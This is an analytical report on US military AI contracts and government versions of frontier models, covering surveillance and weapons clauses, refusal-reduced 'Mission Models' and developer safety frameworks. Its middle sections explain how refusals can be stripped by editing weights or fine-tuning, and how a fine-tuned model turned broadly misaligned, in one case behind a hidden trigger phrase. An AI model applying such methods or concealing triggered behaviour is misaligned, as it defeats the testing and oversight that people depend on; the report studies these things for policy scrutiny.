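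The sentence on weapons bars the military from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." It therefore applies to a weapon only if another rule already requires human control of it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in the passage Warren quotes, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and a lawyer could argue that this is less than human control. OpenAI's limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same authorities already require human approval.

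The weapons language constrains the department only a little. If the military broke its own policy on human control, it would also break its contract, and OpenAI could end the deal, but the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group that Warren cites, went slightly too far in concluding that the language does nothing "at all to constrain" the department.

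The contract's original sentences on surveillance mostly list laws. When the military uses the system for intelligence activities, it must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, other named authorities and "applicable DoD directives." The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information." The word "unconstrained" could greatly narrow this ban, because almost any internal procedure might count as a constraint.

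The March additions are stronger. Under them, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The department also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." Carson thinks this would go beyond current law if the department applied it in good faith. It also covers the issue over which talks with Anthropic reportedly failed, so the Pentagon gave OpenAI, at least on paper, something close to what it had refused Anthropic a few days earlier.

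Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around the clause. The clause mentions FISA, which gives "surveillance" a technical meaning, roughly the interception of communications by a device. The lawyer could therefore claim that analyzing purchased location records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following a target over time, so those words might not cover a single query about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York.

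One weakness of this reading is that the clause expressly names commercially acquired information as a means of doing what it forbids. If analyzing purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, that reference would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. However, a court would probably decide the question only if OpenAI or the Pentagon sued the other. Until then, the department's lawyers can act on their own interpretation.

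The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a larger gap. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, found the qualifications so loose that the government could "drive a truck through" them. Jake Laperruque, whose Tech Policy Press article Warren quotes, wrote that the two words could "dramatically undercut" the clause, because agencies collect a lot of data about Americans incidentally while pursuing someone else. Warren asked OpenAI whether it would count as deliberate if the military stored such data and searched it later. The answer is not in the published language.

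OpenAI replies that critics should not judge the clauses on their own. It says it is "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because it also relies on existing law, its own technical safeguards, staff with security clearances and a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. Thezvi reports that Anthropic considers the cloud restriction irrelevant because the military would run such models in the cloud anyway. In a message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's technical layer "safety theater," though Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

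### Can a contract freeze the law?

OpenAI also claims that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today."

The published wording supports this for one document, Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with its date, January 25, 2023. A lawyer could argue that later versions don't count. But the sentence with that date is about testing AI in weapons. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable" directives. Lawyers would normally read both phrases to mean the rules in force when the military uses the system.

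The years in the statutes' names don't support OpenAI's claim. "FISA Act of 1978" names a law that Congress has amended many times, and few people would think the parties meant to restore the original text. According to thezvi, almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected the claim, although he thought it was arguable for Directive 3000.09.

The published text mostly fails to freeze the applicable laws as they stood on the day of signing. The parties could easily have written a clause that does this, and an unpublished section may contain one. Without it, if Congress or the Pentagon made a new form of surveillance lawful, the department could cite its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes," and OpenAI would have to rely on the general ban in the March additions.

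### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

The terms Google and xAI accepted for classified work are harder to establish. The January strategy applied to both companies, so their contracts should contain an any-lawful-use provision. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests they accepted the provision with little resistance, but he said this while pressuring Anthropic.

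OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and in March Warren asked whether later suppliers would get them. Neither shows that Google or xAI received OpenAI's language on domestic surveillance. When The Intercept published its contract documents, the government had not released either company's terms for classified networks, so Google and xAI may have OpenAI's limits, different ones or none beyond the law.

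Of the eight companies that the Pentagon named on May 1, some, such as OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, while others, such as Nvidia and Oracle, mainly supply the chips or data centers that models run on. If a cloud company sells the military access to another developer's model, the developer's restrictions apply to the military only through the cloud company's contract. Anthropic's restrictions already worked this way, because the partners that delivered Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to its usage policy.

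Michael told reporters in September that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent quotes him as calling multiple models the "number one idea." Using several models is sensible procurement, since the best model changes every few months. It also weakens any developer that wants to impose a limit, because the Pentagon can move the work to a competitor that has not asked for that limit.

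### Intelligence agencies

OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, will not use the company's services. Those agencies would need a new agreement to do so.

This commitment appears in OpenAI's description of the March changes but not in the clauses it quotes, so it is unclear whether the contract includes it. It also excludes certain agencies but not intelligence work in general. The contract's original surveillance paragraph opens with the words "For intelligence activities," which implies that some intelligence use is allowed. An intelligence officer in a combatant command could presumably use ChatGPT for a task that an NSA analyst could not. The Central Intelligence Agency is not part of the Pentagon and would need its own agreement.

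Warren asked OpenAI whether it planned to extend the deal to the excluded agencies. A new agreement could set different limits on surveillance, and OpenAI has not promised to publish any such agreement.

More is publicly known about Claude because of the lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage policy for this work allowed some intelligence collection as well as analysis. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so it did not cover the usual targets of agencies that collect foreign intelligence.

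The NSA apparently remained interested in Anthropic after the designation. The court cites news reports from around April 2026 that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, which Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. The NSA is part of the department that had just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, and Lin saw the reported deployment as evidence that the government did not believe its own warning. The court's opinion does not give the terms of the NSA's use.

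Warren, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the military used Claude to identify and prioritize targets in Iran after Hegseth announced the designation. According to media reports in the D.C. Circuit's record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

### What happens when a company tries to enforce its terms

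The Venezuela episode shows how hard it is for a supplier to check on its customer. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so asking Palantir was one of the few ways to find out. An Anthropic executive asked, and Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance or about the operation itself. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

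A signed contract containing the limits did not protect Anthropic either. According to Warren, the Pentagon agreed to both restrictions in July 2025. It later designated the company for refusing to give them up.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated it. No one else, including an American whose location records the military had searched, has an obvious way to enforce the terms. Warren reports that Tillipman doubted the agreement gave even OpenAI much protection against a breach. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes trying to enforce the terms riskier. If "deny" means declining to allow something, the word describes a filter that blocks a prompt at least as well as it describes Anthropic's written policy. OpenAI runs its own filters, so it could fit the majority's definition more closely than Anthropic did.

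The published terms also cover only how the military uses a model, and none of them mentions training. If the Pentagon had OpenAI fine-tune a model on classified intelligence, the limits on surveillance and weapons would still apply to the new model, but the published terms would not require either party to tell anyone that it existed.

The parties can change the terms just as quietly. OpenAI and the Pentagon revised theirs within three days, and the public could read the new language because OpenAI, under heavy criticism, chose to post it. Warren asked both sides for the full contract by April 6, and in July she was still complaining about the lack of detail. OpenAI points to a working group that the Pentagon plans to convene for future questions about privacy and new capabilities, whose members would come from the AI companies, the cloud providers and the department.

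## How government versions of models are made

The published terms for classified work limit how the military may use a model but leave the developer free to change the model itself. A developer can supply the same weights it sells to the public, adjust the model so that it refuses less, train it further on government data, or train a new model from scratch. A single product can combine these approaches. The choice determines how much of the developer's earlier safety testing still applies, since test results describe only the weights and filters tested.

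### An unchanged model on a government network

In the simplest case, an engineer copies the model's weights onto servers approved for government data. The weights don't change, so the model would answer as it does for the public if given the same prompts, instructions and settings. Most of the work goes into the systems around the model.

Preparing a government version of a model can take months. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Pentagon added it to GenAI.mil at the end of August. A former defense official who had worked on such preparations called the process "arduous." Staff have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will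 ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

Private companies do some of this work too. Nicolas Chaillan, whose platform Ask Sage serves thousands of Pentagon teams, told Fortune (2026) that the market for the infrastructure is probably worth $2 billion.

The platform a model runs on can matter more to a user than the model's weights. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, GenAI.mil, which couldn't connect to an email inbox or let the official build agents.

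If the weights are unchanged, the developer's tests of the model's knowledge and abilities remain valid. A model that could not help a novice make a pathogen on the public service still can't do so on a military network. Tests of the whole product are less reliable, because the public product includes filters and hidden instructions that the government's copy may lack, and military users may connect the model to documents and software that the original tests didn't cover. An outsider could still learn a good deal about an unchanged model by testing the public version, provided the developer said which public model it was.

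### Making a model refuse less

Besides loosening a filter or rewriting the instructions that precede each prompt, a developer can fine-tune the model on helpful answers to requests that it used to refuse. Changing the weights to reduce refusals can be surprisingly easy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 openly available chat models. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it read harmful requests and harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to find a direction in the model's internal space. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write anything along that direction, it mostly stopped refusing, and its other abilities barely changed. Anyone who holds the weights can do this, which in practice means the developer, or a host or customer that the developer has given them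 to.

Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work requires the company to help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters at the government's request," according to The Jerusalem Post. The wording suggests changes to the software around Gemini more than to its weights. Google's commercial interface already lets customers choose how strictly it blocks several categories of harmful content, and the clause could refer to little more than that. It could also cover protections that no commercial customer can switch off. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, condemned both this commitment and Google's acceptance that it can't veto the government's uses, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

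Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, citing the "full discretion" that OpenAI kept over its safety mechanisms. OpenAI has also promised not to give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and it accuses unnamed competitors of having reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers. But OpenAI's discretion also allows it to loosen its safety mechanisms. It could decide that a military model should answer more questions about explosives without breaking its promise, as long as the model had some safety training and some guardrails.

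If a developer changes only a filter, its test results for the model alone still apply, but its findings about how well the complete product resists misuse no longer do. If it changes the weights, it also has to repeat its tests of refusals and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into complying). Tests for dangerous abilities are more likely to remain valid, because developers often run them on a version that doesn't refuse. However, a developer that released a capable model because its safeguards were strong can't rely on that reasoning after loosening them.

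### The "Mission Models" clause

The most explicit known request for an adjusted model appears in the disputed text of P00003, the expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. Biddle found that OpenAI was required to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets." The document defines Mission Models as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates." It does not identify the problem sets or which requests the models should stop refusing.

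OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be a draft the Pentagon had proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the language about refusals and the Pentagon removed it before signing. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the text was the signed version. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

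Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Under Secretary Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing." He promised a full account of how the Pentagon came to release it, and later stopped replying. The lawyer eventually promised the correct version.

OpenAI's account is plausible. A company would be reckless to lie about a signed contract that the government had just promised to release, and the lawyer may have confirmed the text because the Pentagon had sent the same wrong file to everyone. The correct P00003 would show whether OpenAI's account is true, but the Pentagon had not produced it when Biddle published his article.

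Both denials also concern only the phrase "minimal refusal rates." Neither spokesman denied that OpenAI was testing and refining Mission Models. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. The final contract therefore seems to keep the task in some form, but outsiders don't know how it defines the models.

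Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model." It could also mean removing only the refusals that get in the way of military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would regard many such refusals as malfunctions. A developer could train those away while leaving the model's refusal to help with nerve agents intact. But the definition makes no exception for requests as dangerous as that, and a contracting officer could have read it as a demand for as few refusals as OpenAI could achieve.

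### Further training on government data

A developer can also fine-tune a model on government documents to teach it things that its public training data lacked. Fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights. A method called low-rank adaptation takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights that modify their effect.

Brandon Stackpole, an Army program manager, describes a typical sequence in *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article for the military communications association AFCEA. The model first trains on unclassified military material to learn the jargon and how to structure a brief. It then trains on classified documents inside a data center with no internet connection. Finally, analysts with security clearances correct the model and rank its answers, and further training adjusts its weights toward the answers they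 prefer. Developers also use this last technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on public models. Stackpole works on classified network connections and describes a general method, so his article isn't evidence that the Army has built such a model.

He also claims that curated training data ensures the model "only knows what we want it to know." That is wrong for a fine-tuned model, which keeps most of what it learned from the internet in pretraining. This matters for safety because the new material combines with the old. A model that has learned textbook chemistry and then trains on classified weapons reports may be able to do things that neither source would have taught it alone. Even if tests found that the public model lacked a dangerous ability, the fine-tuned model might have it, so the developer would have to test abilities again as well as refusals.

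An agency that only wants answers from its own files can use retrieval-augmented generation without training the model, so the weights don't change. A search program finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. Stackpole recommends adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model. Retrieval is usually better for supplying facts, because staff can correct a document in minutes, while fine-tuning is better for teaching a style, a specialized vocabulary or the habits of an experienced analyst.

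### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks had until then processed secret documents but had not been trained on them, and earlier contracts for training had covered only older computer vision systems and commercially available data.

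The official said the Pentagon would first train models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and measure how well they performed. It would then copy a company's model into a data center accredited for classified projects and train the copy there on secret material, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

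Owning the data doesn't settle who owns the resulting weights, and the published summaries of the plan don't address this. A more practical problem is that the restriction on staff could make it hard to investigate a fine-tuned model that behaved oddly. The developer's researchers would be best able to work out why, but most of them couldn't look at the data it was trained on, and the officials who could might not know what to look for.

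The main security risk is that a model could reveal secrets from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a commercial model can leak the data it was trained on. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes began reciting passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word with about $200 worth of queries. OpenAI had trained the model not to do this, and ordinary testing had not revealed the problem.

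A military model would not be open to the public, so Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worries more about leaks inside the Defense Department. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports his concern that if everyone used the same model, people could learn things they weren't cleared to know. With retrieval, the search program can check a user's clearance before it fetches each document. A model's weights can't be restricted this way, because training spreads what the model learned from one document across many numbers that also serve other purposes.

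The Pentagon could reduce the risk by training a separate model, or at least a separate add-on, for each level of access, but this would create more versions to test. The Pentagon would presumably also have to classify each set of weights at the level of the most sensitive document used to train it, and any outside examiner would then need that level of clearance to study the model.

By early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor any of the companies had publicly confirmed that training on classified data had begun. The blacked-out section on Mission Models might cover such training, or it might cover only refusals.

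### Side effects of fine-tuning

The case for retesting a model after fine-tuning rests mostly on experiments in which training on one thing changed how the model behaved in other ways. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. Ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers were enough to make the model obey most harmful instructions, and the training cost less than 20 cents.

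Their results for harmless data are more relevant to a government customer that doesn't want to remove safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested it on 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A plausible explanation is that the new training rewards the model for always helping and includes no examples of refusal, so it becomes less likely to refuse.

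*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, describes an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising the enslavement of humans by AI. On a set of selected questions it did this about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In an expanded study that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate was as high as 50% in some models.

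When the same researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class, the broad misbehavior did not appear. This should reassure anyone who wants to train a military model on openly stated military tasks, because the effect seems to depend on the model learning to deceive or harm the person it is serving. In another version, however, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

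Developers can also repair such damage if they notice it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behavior.

These experiments show that good results for a public model are weak evidence about a fine-tuned version of it, even if the fine-tuning was brief and its purpose was innocent. They can't show that any existing government version is unsafe, because none of them used military data and the models tested are now old. A careful developer would also mix safety examples into its fine-tuning, which usually limits the loss of refusals.

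### Training from scratch

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers, so every weight is new. Training takes a very large data center, months of work and an enormous amount of text. A government version made this way is more likely than any other kind to exceed a legal threshold based on computation. No earlier safety test would apply to it, because there is no earlier model.

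None of the four companies has disclosed a frontier language model that it trained from scratch for the government. The cost would be hard to justify because even a large archive of intelligence reports is small next to the text used in pretraining. The developer would have to train on mostly the same public data as before and would end up with something close to its commercial model. A customer might still want a model trained from scratch if it distrusted the origin of the commercial model's training data, or if it needed a model for radar signals or other data that language models rarely see.

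In a cheaper option between these two, a company could take its base model, which has been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions or refuse requests, and train it separately for government use. The resulting model would share the public version's expensive pretraining but might never have received its safety training. Buyers and reporters could reasonably call this model "custom-built," but they could also use that term for a finished product that the developer had merely fine-tuned for a few days.

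### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Google and xAI have disclosed very little about how their named government products differ from their commercial ones, so the kinds listed for them below are inferences from descriptions with little detail.

| Product | Probable kind | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Adjusted and further trained | The training data, the test results and how much less the models refuse |
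| ChatGPT Gov | Unchanged model | Whether OpenAI altered any refusals |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unchanged model in a separate environment | Whether the weights match those of a commercial model |
| Gemini for Government | Unchanged model on GenAI.mil | Whether Google supplies the same weights and filters to classified networks |
| Grok for Government | Unclear | Whether xAI changed the weights, refusals or filters, and who tested the result |

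Anthropic has disclosed the most about its government models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information," understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) adds that the models can run in top secret environments.

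Better language skills and a better understanding of specialized documents suggest that the model's weights were changed, and Anthropic's lawsuit refers to a fine-tuned Claude model for classified networks. According to AIChief, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, told the court that to his knowledge Anthropic was the only AI company whose security-cleared staff had developed models for classified use. Those staff did not necessarily train Claude on classified data. Developers can teach a model to handle classified documents by using invented ones with realistic markings, and Anthropic probably did something like that if The Decoder is right that models had not learned from classified data before March 2026.

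Anthropic also wrote that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. Taken at face value, this means the company tested the government weights themselves, which is the right thing to do. But the announcement gives no results. Some results must differ from the public model's, since Anthropic deliberately changed how often the government models refuse, and readers can't tell which requests those models no longer refuse.

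In its June 2025 launch of OpenAI for Government, OpenAI (2025) offered its most capable models in secure environments through ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov. It listed "custom models for national security" separately, available on a limited basis, so ChatGPT Gov is probably a standard model in a government package. The company did not explain how it makes the custom models or say who had bought one. Mission Models may be a later name for them.

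ChatGPT Mil also appears to be a standard model. A defense official told Nextgov/FCW that the engineers had built it "to be separate from the commercial model." The official was explaining why sensitive data needs its own environment, so this could mean a separate copy of the usual weights. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not train its models on what service members type into ChatGPT Mil. Vincent lists its main features as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and files, so a unit can make one without changing the weights.

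Gemini for Government was the first product on GenAI.mil. Nextgov/FCW reports that this version has additional security functions, but these again describe the system around the model rather than the model itself. Google's promise to adjust safety settings is part of a separate agreement for classified work, and there is no public sign that it affected the version on GenAI.mil.

The official announcement of Grok for Government, which the Pentagon attributes to Starshield AI, mentions deeper reasoning and a choice of "auto, fast, and expert" modes. The consumer version of Grok has offered modes with the same names, so these modes aren't evidence of a military model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a promise about training on user data for ChatGPT Mil but not for Grok.

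The trade press sometimes makes the products sound more distinctive than the evidence supports. In September, Vincent's article on the move away from Anthropic called the models at the Pentagon "military-tuned" and those on GenAI.mil "government-tuned," but didn't explain what the tuning involved. The terms could refer to new weights, looser filters or instructions placed before each prompt.

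## Whether company safety policies cover government versions

A developer's own safety framework is the first rule that might require it to test a model after loosening its refusals or training it further on military documents. Whether the framework applies depends largely on how the company describes a release. Anthropic promises to report on models it has deployed "publicly," and OpenAI applies its process to models it has deployed "externally." A model on a classified network fits OpenAI's word much better than Anthropic's, though neither promise mentions government products by name.

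METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to publish and follow one. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a biological attack or an AI system that sabotages the people using it. Companies put their rules about surveillance and targeting in separate usage policies, so a company could follow its framework while the military used its model to pick targets.

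### Three questions for each framework

Company safety frameworks can differ in whether they cover government versions of models, whether they require a new assessment when the developer changes a model for government, and whether they commit the company to publishing the result. The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated April 15; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published April 17. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. xAI also has a risk management framework.

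| Developer | Does it cover government versions? | Does changing the model trigger a new assessment? | Does the company publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not clearly | No specific trigger | Only for models its reports cover, with redactions |
| OpenAI | Probably, if the model is capable enough | Sometimes | Normally at launch, with no stated rule for classified networks |
| Google | Its general aims are broad enough | Unclear | Unclear |
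| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Anthropic's "publicly deployed" models

Anthropic's main commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all "publicly deployed" models, plus any "internally deployed" model that could pose much greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than the models in earlier reports. The policy doesn't define either phrase. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov only to national security customers, so few people would call it publicly deployed, and the internal category seems meant for models that Anthropic's own staff use.

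The narrower reading seems stronger, though some of Anthropic's wording supports a broader one. The passage on scope opens with a general promise to cover "the risks of Anthropic's models and actions," and in a summary of the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described reports that quantify risk "across all our deployed models." But the narrower wording comes right after the general promise, and lawyers usually give specific wording priority. Anthropic also reserves the right to add other models voluntarily, which it would hardly need to do if the reports already had to cover every model.

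The policy mentions government deployment once. Discussing systems that might carry out sabotage, Anthropic writes that the danger "may come to apply to AI systems deployed within government," but only "down the line." Claude had been on classified systems for about two years when this version took effect. The threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and can act with moderate autonomy. Claude may already have met part of that description in its military use.

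Anthropic's safety policy has no specific requirement for retraining a model for government. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Fine-tuning Claude on intelligence reports would probably meet neither condition. The October 2024 version of the policy was more useful here because it required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, which includes fine-tuning.

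The tests could also miss the ability that matters most in a military model. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now it measures progress toward that threshold only in AI research. A model retrained to help design missiles could get much better at designing them without coming closer to the threshold as Anthropic measures it.

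If Anthropic did put Claude Gov in a Risk Report, the public version might have large gaps. The company can redact information to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, though it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. Even then, Anthropic can withhold from the reviewer what the law forbids it to share, which would presumably include classified test results if the reviewer had no clearance.

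One internal review does seem to apply to Pentagon deals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must check that major contracts comply with it. The officer could insist on new tests before Anthropic delivered a modified model, but the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the results of the review.

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on tests of a new model. Anthropic's policy mentions system cards but does not require one for Claude Gov, and its launch announcement for those models gave no test results.

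A bad result might not stop a deployment anyway. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

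### OpenAI's "externally deployed" models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by their capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The levels don't depend on the customer or on a legal compute threshold, so even a military model fine-tuned with little compute could reach one.

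OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is tied more closely to the law, applying to models that meet the definitions in California or EU law and that OpenAI has "deployed externally," plus some internal ones. The Pentagon is external to OpenAI, so a classified deployment is hard to exclude on that ground. A fine-tuned model might not meet the legal definitions, however.

This document also has the clearest trigger for a new assessment. OpenAI says it will reassess a model and update its report if it has reason to think its earlier conclusion about acceptable risk no longer holds, such as when the model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training." Fine-tuning on government data fits that description quite well. But the promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act, which may not include a model that runs only on an American military network. For other models,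 OpenAI says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an update.

OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches." It doesn't say whether delivering a modified model to a classified network counts as a launch. The public system card would arguably cover an unchanged model, but not one with new weights.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards also work only if the company can watch how customers use the model. Militaries run influence operations, for example, and OpenAI considers these a risk best handled by monitoring after deployment. It says its methods for assessing manipulation are at an early stage, so if it couldn't properly monitor a classified deployment, it would lack a mature test before release as well as reliable supervision afterward. OpenAI also acknowledges that no one can fully study nuclear weapons risk outside a classified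 setting, so it would need the government's help to assess a model trained on classified weapons reports.

Neither framework is designed for the ordinary risks of war. The newer one concerns incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the strike on the Iranian school killed more than 100. But OpenAI limits its assessment to four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation; and loss of control over a model. A commander who orders a strike after a model misidentifies a building has not lost control of the model in the sense OpenAI describes, so a model could pass all of OpenAI's tests and still contribute to such a strike.

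Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's Critical level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for its release. A military cyber unit would be interested in the abilities those safeguards restrict, so a Pentagon version of such a model would put more pressure on the framework than an office chatbot does.

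OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with no separate stage for government use. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These controls presumably depend on OpenAI running the computers. If the Pentagon carries out its plan to train copies of commercial models in accredited government data centers, someone would have to build equivalent controls there.

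OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any "frontier reinforcement learning training run." Military analysts who rank a model's answers supply data for reinforcement learning. But a short run on a few thousand rankings might not count as a frontier run, and OpenAI was still working on the rules.

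### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its framework as a set of protocols for severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models." It adds in *Frontier safety* that it looks for dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle," which includes fine-tuning. These aims are broad enough to cover Gemini on a classified network, but they don't commit the company to retesting each military version or publishing the results.

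Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate," which leaves the choice mostly to the company. In its analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the latest version's tougher security standard but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

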